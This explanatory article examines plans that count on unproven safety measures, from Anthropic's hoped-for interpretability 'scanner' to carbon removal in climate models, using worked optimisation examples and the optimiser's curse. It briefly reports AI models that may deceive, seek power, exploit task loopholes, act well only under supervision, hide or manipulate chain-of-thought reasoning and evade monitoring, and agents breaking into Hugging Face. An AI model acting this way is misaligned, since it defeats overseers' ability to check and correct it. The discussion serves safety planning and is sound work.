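# Planning on unproven safety measures in AI development and forecasting

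## What it means to rely on a safety measure that is not yet proven

Some of the plans that artificial intelligence (AI) companies make for future systems rely on safety techniques that do not exist yet. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described such a plan in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Before releasing its most capable models, Anthropic would examine them with a tool that did not yet exist but would work something like a brain scan. Developers would look for tendencies to deceive people or to seek power, retrain the model if they found any, and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked.

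An AI model of this kind consists of billions of numbers that emerge from training. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read off from them why the model gives a particular answer. Researchers in interpretability, then a young field, try to work out what the numbers compute. Amodei reported that Anthropic had located over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that each match a concept a person can recognise, in one medium-sized model. Its researchers had also traced some of the steps between features. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates Austin. But Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found roughly 3 per cent at most.

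The scanner is an *assumed measure*, a safety technology that a plan or forecast counts on before anyone has shown that it works under the conditions where people will need it. Another assumed measure is the use of AI systems to do much of the research on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Outside AI, many climate scenarios include the removal of carbon dioxide from the air on a scale nobody has reached. The chance that an assumed measure does not work when people need it is its *failure probability*, or q.

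### Plans, forecasts and scenarios

A plan is a set of actions that somebody intends to take. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it can be wrong even if everybody does what they intended. The two often appear together. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, state a plan to build an automated AI researcher and forecast that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

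A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, and its author need not think it likely. A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. For example, Pachocki (2026) forecasts in *An Alien Mind* that if AI development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. If governments slowed development down, the forecast would not apply, so it would not have been wrong.

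Claims about the benefits of AI often take this form but omit the condition. "Advanced AI will cure diseases" may mean "advanced AI will cure diseases if somebody can make it safe", and a reader who misses the condition in effect sets q to zero.

### Exposure, lock-in, hedge, fallback, trigger

Suppose a swimmer sets out across a lake, trusting an inflatable float she has never used in deep water. Her *exposure* is the amount of hazard she relies on the float to protect her from, here the stretch of water she could not swim without it. *Lock-in* is the point after which she can no longer reduce that exposure without unacceptable losses, here because the way back is too long to swim unaided. A *hedge* is an action taken now that will help if the float fails, such as asking a friend to row alongside. Her *fallback* is what she will do once she finds that the float has failed, which is to climb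 into the boat. The *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts the fallback. She decided on shore to call the boat as soon as the rim of the float dipped under water.

The hedge takes up her friend's afternoon whether or not the float holds. The fallback requires nothing until she uses it, but she would have no fallback without the hedge. If she had no boat and planned to swim back instead, the trigger would have to come before lock-in to be useful.

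In practice, a developer may slow down partly because of developments it had not defined as triggers. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two developments behind the company's concern: its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Only the Critical level was a trigger in the strict sense, because OpenAI had written it down beforehand.

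### Assumption-based planning

Military planners met the problem of hidden assumptions long before AI companies did. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army around 1990, when extrapolating current trends into a single most likely future had begun to look unsafe. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. Their method has five steps:

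1. Find the assumptions, including those that nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period that the plan covers.
3. Set signposts: events or thresholds that show that an assumption is weakening.
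4. Take shaping actions, which in the usual case make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for its failure.

An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly were it false, which is different from being important in the everyday sense. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations and had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but its operations would have stayed much the same if it had to fight alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and its whole concept of future battle would have been in trouble if they were not. This second assumption was implicit, as were eight of the 23 that the RAND team found in the Army's concept.

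A decade later, Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrated the steps with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The weather report is a signpost, and phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to the garage is also a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Dewar concedes that the number of surprises the method has prevented is difficult to measure, so the case for it rests largely on its users' experience.

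### The five steps applied to the scanning plan

Amodei's plan makes at least four assumptions: that researchers will have a reliable scanner by the time they need one, that a tendency to deceive leaves a trace inside the model that the scanner can detect, that watching the model's behaviour cannot replace the scan, and that a company that gets a bad scan, or no clear scan, will hold the model back. Amodei defends the third assumption openly, comparing questioning a model to find out whether it is deceitful with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The fourth is more implicit. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, which is weaker than a promise not to release them.

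The plan depends on its assumption about timing, since by Amodei's own argument behavioural tests could not fill the gap. His own dates also put that assumption in doubt. He would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's stated goal was that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but this was a target rather than a forecast. He adds that partial progress is still useful, because every advance helps researchers to diagnose some problems. The company would still have to decide what to do about the problems that a partial scanner missed.

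An exercise that Amodei describes could provide a signpost. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If Anthropic repeated the exercise on each new model, a falling success rate would be a warning. Dewar and his co-authors insist that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead, which is hard to ensure when the model being observed may itself be deceptive. It also helps if someone other than the developer observes the model. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards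 and its monitoring.

The signs so far are mixed. In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment and that all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from it. Interpretability is therefore in real use, but it is still well short of reliably detecting most problems. In the same update, Anthropic retired its alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would be most effective. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that AI systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

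Most of Amodei's proposals are shaping actions. He wants more scientists to work on interpretability, rival companies to invest in it, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give democracies time to work on interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.

Hedges are scarcer than shaping actions, an imbalance Dewar noticed among planners in general. Shaping actions are usually easier to think of, because finding a hedge requires imagining that the assumption has already failed. For this plan, a hedge would be any safeguard that works on a model nobody can read. Anthropic's roadmap includes some, such as close monitoring of all its internal AI development and prototypes of isolated computing environments. A commitment to pause would have been a firmer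 fallback, but according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic has dropped that commitment, and the roadmap's goals are non-binding.

### Degrees of demonstration

How vulnerable an assumed measure is depends on the evidence for it so far. At the weakest level, someone has only explained why the measure ought to work. Much of the hope for automated alignment research is still at this stage. Fortune (2026) reports that some people expect self-improving AI to find new ways of aligning models, while many safety experts fear the self-improvement itself. The next level is a result on a weak system, such as the blue teams' discovery of a planted fault. Stronger evidence would be a result on a model as capable as the one in the plan. Stronger still would be a record of the measure working in use, over many tasks that no tester chose.

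A model can do well in tests and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and restored limited access.

The gap between a weak system and the needed capability is harder to close, because nobody can yet calculate how results from the weak system will carry over to a more capable one. Engineers can learn about a bridge from a scale model because they know how the forces change with size, but AI researchers have no comparable rule. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations, and he doubts that people can develop one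 soon without help from more powerful AI. More capable models also meet situations that differ more from their training.

Greater capability can also remove the feature that made a measure work. OpenAI's main bet for checking alignment has been to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers reward only the results, without supervising the reasoning, the model should have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. The reasoning has become mixed up with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. A test on the earliest reasoning models would not have revealed any of these three changes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its newest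 model is better aligned overall than its predecessor, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. The evidence that it is harder to monitor comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

Early successes also warrant caution because a measure that will fail later would often pass an early test too. To use invented figures, suppose that a technique that will hold up at high capability passes a test on a weak model 95 per cent of the time, and that one that will not hold up passes 80 per cent of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a pass should then believe that the technique will hold up with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. An early success is strong evidence only if a technique that will fail later would probably have failed the test.

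Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which make such a gap easy to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A weak model is a different context from a strong one, so anyone who offers evidence from a weak model also has to argue why it applies to a strong one.

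### How this differs from ordinary uncertainty

Every plan rests on guesses, but a farmer who sows without knowing the summer's weather can draw on decades of weather records. A method for catching deception by a system more capable than its overseers cannot be fully tested until that system exists, and by then the hazard exists too. Even that test could mislead, since the system might behave well only when it detects that people are supervising it. Human attackers also adapt, and Anthropic says that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

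Relying on the measure can also increase the danger. Counting on rain does not change the chance of rain, but it may lead the farmer to plant a crop that needs more water, just as the float leads the swimmer further out. Taking more risk because one believes a safety measure gives protection is called *risk compensation*. Dewar describes a business example in which a company responds to a competitor with a novel and expensive manufacturing strategy, and so becomes dependent on stable interest rates when it was not before.

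A cautious plan might rely on no unproven safety measure and leave 10 units of expected harm. An ambitious plan might create 100 units of harm and rely on a measure that removes all of it if it works, but has probability q of removing none. The ambitious plan's expected harm is then 100q, which is lower than the cautious plan's only if q is below 0.1. The measure must therefore be more than 90 per cent reliable to make up for the extra risk.

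Whether relying on an unproven safety measure adds exposure in AI depends on what developers would do without it. Amodei holds that AI progress is inexorable and that people can only steer it. If so, the hazard will arrive with or without a scanner, and hoping for one adds no exposure. Pachocki, writing 17 months later, says that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if it has to, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. If companies can choose their pace, confidence in a future scanner gives them a reason to go faster. Amodei's own case for export controls also suggests that pace is a choice, since it relies on democracies being able to use their lead to wait.

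## Why optimisation leans on the assumed measure

A planner can come to depend heavily on an assumed measure without special faith in it, just by looking for the cheapest plan and leaving the measure's possible failure out of the costs. A small example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner faces a hazard. She can remove part of it now with methods she already understands and leave the remaining share, x, to a measure that somebody will develop later. An AI company, for example, might leave some alignment problems to future automated researchers. The share x is the plan's exposure, which ranges from 0 if she does not rely on the measure at all to 1 if she relies on it entirely.

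Acting now costs 100(1 − x)². Because of the square, each further reduction in the hazard costs more than the last. Removing a tenth of the hazard now costs 1, removing half costs 25 and removing all of it costs 100. The later measure costs 30x, but the planner will not have to pay for years. She therefore multiplies the cost by 0.6 to get its *present value*, the sum she would have to set aside today to meet it, which is 18x. If the measure fails, she pays for the damage instead, which comes to 400x, or 240x in present value.

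A planner who assumes success minimises

100(1 − x)² + 18x

She gains by shifting more of the hazard to the later measure as long as the saving on early action exceeds the extra cost later. Per unit shifted, the saving is 200(1 − x) and the extra cost is 18, so she stops where 200(1 − x) = 18, which gives x = 0.91. She deals with 9 per cent of the hazard now and leaves 91 per cent for later, at an expected cost of 0.8 + 16.4 = 17.2.

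Now suppose the measure fails with probability q = 0.2. Each unit of hazard left for later then costs an average of 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 240 = 62.4. Her plan therefore has an average cost of 0.8 + 62.4 × 0.91 = 57.6, more than three times what she expected. To find the best plan, she replaces 18 with 62.4 in her calculation. Setting 200(1 − x) = 62.4 gives x = 0.69, with an average cost of 52.7.

| Plan | Cost if the measure works | Cost if it fails | Average cost at q = 0.2 |
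|---|---|---|---|
| Assume success (x = 0.91) | 17.2 | 219.2 | 57.6 |
| Include failure (x = 0.69) | 22.1 | 174.9 | 52.7 |

The better plan still relies on the unproven measure for over two thirds of the hazard, so heavy reliance is not always a mistake. This plan also looks worse most of the time, so anyone judging the two planners by their usual results would favour the wrong one. The measure works in four cases out of five, and in those cases the planner who ignored the possibility of failure comes out 4.9 ahead. In the fifth case the measure fails, and she loses 44.4 more than she needed to.

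The first planner's forecast was wrong by much more than her choice of x added to the cost. She expected a cost of 17.2, but her plan costs 57.6 on average, which is 40.4 more. A better choice of x would have saved only 4.9. The other 35.5 is the cost of the hazard when the measure is unreliable. She could have known about that cost, but she could not have avoided it by planning better.

### The value of the stochastic solution

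The gap of 4.9 between the two plans is a form of what operations researchers call the *value of the stochastic solution*, the average improvement a planner gets from taking uncertainty into account. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) *The value of the stochastic solution* (Birge, 1982) compares the best plan under uncertainty with the plan made by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average. *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, a chapter of gamma-opt's online notes on planning under uncertainty, defines the term slightly more broadly. It compares the best plan under uncertainty with a plan made for a single reference scenario, which is usually the average one but need not be. The 4.9 fits the broader definition, with success as the reference scenario.

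Under Birge's stricter definition, the value in this example is zero. A planner who replaced the uncertain late cost with its average, 62.4, would arrive at the best plan, x = 0.69, without modelling the two outcomes separately. Her colleague went wrong by using the cost of the good outcome instead of the average.

Planning for the average case is not always good enough. In gamma-opt's example, a farmer has to divide his land between crops before he knows whether yields will be average, 20 per cent lower or 20 per cent higher. If he plans for an average year, he expects a profit of $118,600, but across the three kinds of year that plan earns an average of $107,240. The best plan under uncertainty earns an average of $108,390, and the difference of $1,150 is called the value of the stochastic solution. As with the hazard, the forecast is wrong by much more ($11,360) than the farmer loses by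 choosing the worse plan.

A planner should not carry such a figure from one problem to another. Maggioni and Wallace, in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, warn that changing a single number in a problem can change the value drastically. They also argue that a plan that ignores uncertainty may still contain useful information, and they suggest asking whether it includes the wrong activities or only the wrong amounts. The plan with x = 0.91 includes the right activities, some early action and some reliance on the later measure, but in the wrong amounts.

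### Where the bias comes from

The main cause in the example is that the first planner's formula omits the cost of failure. Leaving a unit of hazard for later has a true average cost of 62.4, but the formula includes only 18 of it. Minimising the formula more carefully cannot make up for the missing 44.4. If anything, a more thorough search makes things worse, because it finds more places to use the assumed measure, whose cost the formula understates, instead of something else.

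Discounting is a separate cause. The table below gives the best x with and without it.

| | Late costs multiplied by 0.6 | Late costs at full value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure left out | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Failure included, q = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Discounting has little effect on the planner who ignores failure, because it only slightly lowers the measure's already low cost. It affects the planner who includes failure much more, because it also reduces the damage from 400 to 240. She can therefore include failure in her calculation and still rely on the measure considerably more than she would if the damage were immediate. A discount factor of 0.6 is not extreme, since it corresponds to roughly 17 years at 3 per cent a year. Discounting is easy to defend when the damage is financial, because money set aside now can earn a return, but it is harder to defend when the damage is deaths.

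Many models also assume perfect foresight. *Stochastic Optimization*, part of the documentation for the energy-modelling program PyPSA, describes one approach in which the modeller solves the problem separately for each possible gas price, as though the planner knew in advance which price would come true. If the hazard planner did this, she would get x = 0.91 for the world where the measure works and x = 0 for the world where it fails. Each answer is correct if she knows which world she is in. Their average cost is 33.8, against 52.7 for the best plan she could choose without knowing, and an early test of the measure could be worth part of that difference. A modeller who publishes only the success case in effect assumes that the planner knows the outcome in advance and that the measure works.

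The remaining cause is the shape of the cost curve. Suppose acting now cost 100(1 − x), without the square, so that every unit of early action cost the same. Many large planning models are linear in this way because linear problems are easier to solve. The planner who assumes success would then compare 100 per unit now with 18 per unit later and leave everything to the measure. With a failure probability of 0.2, she would compare 100 with 62.4 and still leave everything to the measure. Once q rose above 0.37, the measure would be more expensive than acting now, and she would leave nothing to it.

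Linear models therefore produce extreme plans, and a modeller who tests only a few values of q may wrongly conclude that q does not matter. A common remedy is to cap the measure, for example by requiring x to be at most 0.8. The answer then moves to the cap and stays there, so whoever chose the cap has in practice chosen the plan. Climate modellers have the same problem with carbon removal.

### The optimiser's curse

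So far, the planner has been too optimistic because she left something out. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the plan with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if she leaves nothing out and all her estimates are right on average.

The proof takes a few lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Call the plan with the highest estimate A, and the plan that is truly the best B. They may be the same plan. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because otherwise A would not have won. A's true value is at most as high as B's, because B is the best. It follows that

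A's estimate − A's true value ≥ B's estimate − B's true value

B is the same plan whatever anyone estimates, so the errors on B average zero. The left-hand side must therefore average at least zero. In nearly all realistic cases it averages more than zero, because a plan is more likely to be chosen when its error is favourable.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three equally good plans. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a *standard deviation*, a measure of spread, of 1. The highest of the three estimates falls below the truth only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. On average it exceeds the truth by 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. This average excess grows as more plans are compared, though at a diminishing rate, reaching 1.03 for four equal plans and 1.54 for ten.

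The effect is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the others, since the planner then tends to choose it on merit. In *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed an error in their simulation and found that the effect shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time but still overestimates her choice by 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. If they lie two standard deviations apart, she overestimates it by 0.21.

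The result also holds for costs. A planner who minimises an estimated cost picks a plan partly because somebody has underestimated its cost. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the result for this case and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches the noise in its training data and then does worse on new data.

A rule for accepting or rejecting a single proposal has the same effect as choosing between rivals. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines AI systems that improve through repeated rounds of proposing changes, measuring them and keeping the best. Suppose one proposed change does harm of size e, and the measurement error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e. If the system accepts the change only when it appears to help, the average error among accepted cases is about 1.53e, so the harmful change looks on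 average like an improvement of about 0.5e.

### Why untested measures gain most

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the optimiser's decision may still be the best one available, even though the naive estimate of its value is too high. That is right as long as the estimates are about equally uncertain. When some are much less certain than others, the decision suffers too.

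Suppose three plans are equally good. Two use tested measures, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The third relies on an untested measure, and its error has a standard deviation of 4. If all the errors had the same spread, each plan would have the highest estimate a third of the time. Instead, the untested plan has the highest estimate about 45 per cent of the time. When it does, its estimate exceeds its true value by about 3.5 on average, compared with about 0.7 when a tested plan ranks first.

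Wide errors can also make the estimate for an untested plan too low, so the plan comes last more often than it should. But nobody adopts the plan that comes last, so nobody discovers the underestimate. The errors that remain in the final plan are the favourable ones.

Estimates of an untested measure's cost and effectiveness have wide errors because no trials have narrowed the range of possible values. An optimistic engineer and a pessimistic one can therefore both defend their figures. The estimates are probably also biased, because they tend to omit problems that arise when people build something at full scale. The optimiser's curse would apply even without this bias.

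### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend that the planner treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what she already believed. She starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the value of plans of this kind before she studies any particular one. She then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on each plan's estimate, and ranks the plans by the averages of the updated distributions. If her prior and her account of the errors in the estimates are correct, the plan she chooses is no longer worse, on average, than she expected.

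With normal distributions the update is a weighted average:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true values among plans of this kind, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. The weight w is the share of the variance between estimates that comes from real differences between plans. Suppose the prior average is 0 and s is 3. A tested plan with e = 1 gets a weight of 0.9, and an untested plan with e = 4 gets 0.36. If both have an estimate of 10, the corrected values are 9 and 3.6. The untested plan would need an estimate of 25 to reach a corrected value of 9.

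When all the plans have the same e and the same prior, the correction leaves their order unchanged and lowers only the value the planner should expect from the winner. She may need that value as much as the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates picking the best option from estimating how good the picked option is, and finds that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about. A planner deciding how much hazard to leave to a measure needs to know how good it is, because it may be better than its rivals and still not be good enough.

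### Would a good optimiser not include q?

One objection is that this describes bad optimisation. A competent planner would include the chance that the measure fails, as the second planner did, and correct her estimates for the curse. Optimisation would then protect against over-reliance.

The objection is correct about the method, since the planner can put q = 0.2 into the formula and find x = 0.69. But the example gave her q, and for a real assumed measure somebody has to supply it. The value usually comes from a record of past failures. An assumed measure has no such record, and the planner must choose her exposure before anybody can compile one. The Bayesian correction has the same weakness, because somebody has to supply s and e as well. Ben-Haim accepts that the correction works in theory but asks where the planner is supposed to get the probability distributions.

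Estimating q also brings back the curse. Suppose a planner is choosing among three techniques, each with a true failure probability of 0.2, and her estimates of q have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she picks the technique with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 0.115. She then chooses x = 0.78 and expects a cost of 38.8, but the actual average is 53.6. Her plan is nearly as good as the best one, but she and anyone who relies on her forecast will greatly underestimate the problem.

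The optimiser's curse is weaker when all the plans under consideration rely on the same measure. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project, whose value estimates all contain the same probability of technical success. An error in that probability moves all the estimates together, so no plan is chosen because of it. But if the shared q is too low, every plan still looks too good, and comparing the plans will not reveal the error.

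A rough guess at q is still usually better than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it to zero. In the worked example, where the true q is 0.2, guessing 0.1 or 0.3 leads to a plan only 1.2 worse than the best one, while guessing zero or 0.4 leads to a plan 4.9 worse. A rough guess is therefore useful for choosing a plan, even if it is not good enough for promising how well the plan will do.

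Ben-Haim prefers a method that does without probabilities. The planner decides what outcome she could just accept, and then asks of each plan how wrong its estimate could be before the outcome fell below that level. She chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error. For a single plan, its robustness is

(estimated value − lowest acceptable value) / error scale

The error scale expresses how uncertain one estimate is compared with another. Take a tested plan with an estimated value of 10 and an error scale of 1, and an untested plan with an estimate of 14 and a scale of 4. If the planner can accept an outcome of 6, the tested plan has a robustness of 4 and the untested plan only 2. If she insists on at least 9, the tested plan's robustness falls to 1 and the untested plan's to 1.25, so she should choose the untested plan.

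The planner still has to estimate the error scales, and with little evidence she may estimate them badly. But she can see from the calculation how her target affects her choice. If a modest result is enough for her, she has good reason to stay with tested measures. As she raises her target, the case for the unproven measure gets stronger, and a smaller error is enough to make her plan fail.

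## Carbon removal in climate scenarios

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. When researchers modelled the cheapest ways to meet such targets, nearly every scenario included removing carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air on a scale nobody had attempted.

### The models and the technology

The scenarios come from *integrated assessment models*, computer models that combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Modellers enter a climate target and assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology. Many of the models then search for the set of investments that meets the target at the lowest total cost over the century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the resulting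 scenarios in its reports.

*Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*, or BECCS, is the removal technology that appears most often in these scenarios. Crops and trees take CO2 out of the air as they grow. A power station burns them, or a distillery turns them into ethanol, and the operator captures the resulting CO2 and pumps it into rock deep underground. If farming, transport and processing release less CO2 than the operator stores, the whole process removes CO2 from the air. BECCS also produces energy, which makes a cost-minimising model more likely to select it.

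Chatham House (2020), a British policy institute, traces the idea of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to the late 1990s. In 2007 the IPCC listed BECCS as an option but noted that there was little detailed analysis of it. In the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report in 2014, the scenarios for staying below 2°C had BECCS removing an average of 12.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100. For comparison, the world's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2017 were equivalent to 53.5 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC cautioned in the same report that nobody had yet built and tested BECCS plants at scale.

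### From a carbon budget to late removal

Modellers usually express the target as a carbon budget, the total net CO2 that people may emit before 2100. Only the total counts, so a tonne removed in 2085 makes room for a tonne emitted in 2025. Suppose removal will cost $200 a tonne in 2085. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the present value of that cost is about $11. If there will be enough removal capacity, the cheapest plan skips every present-day cut that costs more than $11 a tonne. At 2 per cent, the present value is about $61, and many more of today's cuts are worth making.

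The same comparison applies between any two years, so the carbon price (the cost of the most expensive emissions cut worth making that year) rises at roughly the discount rate along the cheapest path. It starts low and passes the cost of removal late in the century. From then on, removal expands as fast as the modeller's limits on growth, land and storage allow. Looser limits allow more removal, which leaves more room for early emissions and lowers today's carbon price.

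Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured the effect in a detailed model called WITCH. They combined seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1 to 8 per cent, and three assumptions about technology: no removal, BECCS alone, and BECCS together with *direct air capture*, in which machines extract CO2 from ordinary air. Of the 168 combinations, 164 had a solution. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes and both technologies available, the discount rate had these effects:

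| | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year in which net emissions reach zero | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot (net removal as a share of the budget) | 46% | 16% |

On the path with more overshoot, later generations would have to remove about 300 billion tonnes more CO2 from the air. That path also reaches net zero seven years earlier, because its emissions start higher and have to fall further below zero. An earlier net-zero date can therefore come with heavier reliance on removal.

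Detailed models of this type usually discount at 5 to 6 per cent, in line with market interest rates, while economists asked about long-term public problems suggest 2 to 3 per cent. The discount rate affects the overshoot most when removal is available. Each extra percentage point in the rate adds 1.6 points to the overshoot in the runs without removal, 5.7 points with BECCS alone and 11.7 points with both technologies. But every run assumes perfect foresight about which technologies will be available.

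### How many scenarios relied on removal

*Expert assessment concludes negative emissions scenarios may not deliver* (Vaughan and Gough, 2016) reports that 101 of the 116 below-2°C scenarios in the Fifth Assessment Report used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Chatham House says the same 101 used either BECCS or forest planting, which is much better tested. On either reading, 87 per cent of the scenarios relied on some form of carbon removal. However, the same teams ran the same models many times, so the 116 scenarios are not independent judgements.

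The IPCC also reported what happened to costs when modellers restricted a technology. These are the median increases in the total discounted cost of scenarios that end the century with greenhouse gases equivalent to about 450 parts per million of CO2, roughly the 2°C target:

| Restriction | Median cost increase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon capture and storage | 138% | 29–297% |
| Limited bioenergy | 64% | 44–78% |
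| No new nuclear power stations | 7% | 4–18% |
| Limited wind and solar power | 6% | 2–29% |

An increase of 138 per cent makes the target nearly 2.4 times as expensive. The restriction also rules out carbon capture at coal and gas plants, so not all of the added cost comes from doing without BECCS. The figure is based on only four scenarios. Many models could not meet the target at all under such limits, and the median excludes runs without a solution, so in that respect 138 per cent is too low. On the other hand, the figures reflect what modellers in the early 2010s believed about the alternatives, before the price of solar power fell steeply.

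More importantly, the comparison assumes that carbon capture works whenever a scenario includes it. It therefore measures the technology's value if it works and leaves out what happens if the world counts on it and does not get it.

### What experts thought of the assumptions

Vaughan and Gough invited 18 experts to a one-day workshop to judge the assumptions behind BECCS. The organisers had chosen nine from the modelling literature, and the participants added a tenth. Between four and six people scored each assumption from 0 to 4 on its influence over the models' results, and on four aspects of its quality, such as plausibility and the availability of data. Vaughan and Gough placed an assumption in the "danger zone" if its influence averaged above 2 and its quality below 2.

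The experts rated seven of the ten assumptions poorly. These included all three about bioenergy, which covered the land available, future crop yields and the share of the world's energy that biomass could supply. They also included the three about whether bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) would have supportive policy, public acceptance, and accounting good enough to show that the chain as a whole removes CO2. The experts rated the engineering much higher and unanimously gave the assumed capture rate high marks. Planners would therefore have learned little about the most doubtful assumptions from a successful demonstration plant.

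The sample was only eighteen people, all but one of whom worked at British institutions. Most of them thought the scenarios contained so much BECCS because the models had to stay within a 2°C carbon budget. In their view, the target determined how much removal the models needed, whether or not anyone could deliver it.

### What happens if the removal does not arrive

*An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture in deep mitigation pathways* (Realmonte et al., 2019) compared two models' scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C and 2°C. Direct air capture made the targets much cheaper to meet, but its annual capacity had to grow by an average of 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 every year. By 2100 it used up to 300 exajoules of energy a year, nearly half of what the world uses now. In scenarios where the world followed such a path and then found the technology unavailable, warming overshot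 the target by up to 0.8°C. This worst case illustrates lock-in, because the extra CO2 is already in the air by the time anyone discovers the failure.

In *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues asked experts how much carbon dioxide BECCS, direct air capture and new forests could feasibly remove, and put the range of answers into an integrated assessment model. They used the model to find the best plan under that uncertainty, and found that the uncertainty was a strong reason to cut emissions faster in the near term.

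Grant (2021) reports that if removal has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the best plan cuts annual emissions in 2030 by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes, depending on the assumptions. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so even a modest failure probability can greatly change the plan for the current decade. The effect is in the same direction as in the invented example with q = 0.2.

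### Anderson and Peters's objection

The best-known attack on these scenarios is a short article in the journal *Science*, *The trouble with negative emissions*, by Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (2016). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Warming depends on the total CO2 that people emit, so a plan that allows more emissions now needs more removal later.
2. Most 2°C scenarios include removal on a huge scale, and nobody has shown that it can work at that scale.
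3. A promise of future removal appeals to politicians more than deep cuts today, so it weakens present policy.
4. If removal then falls short, the world is stuck with higher temperatures.
5. The people who suffer most will be poor communities with low emissions, who did not choose to take the risk.

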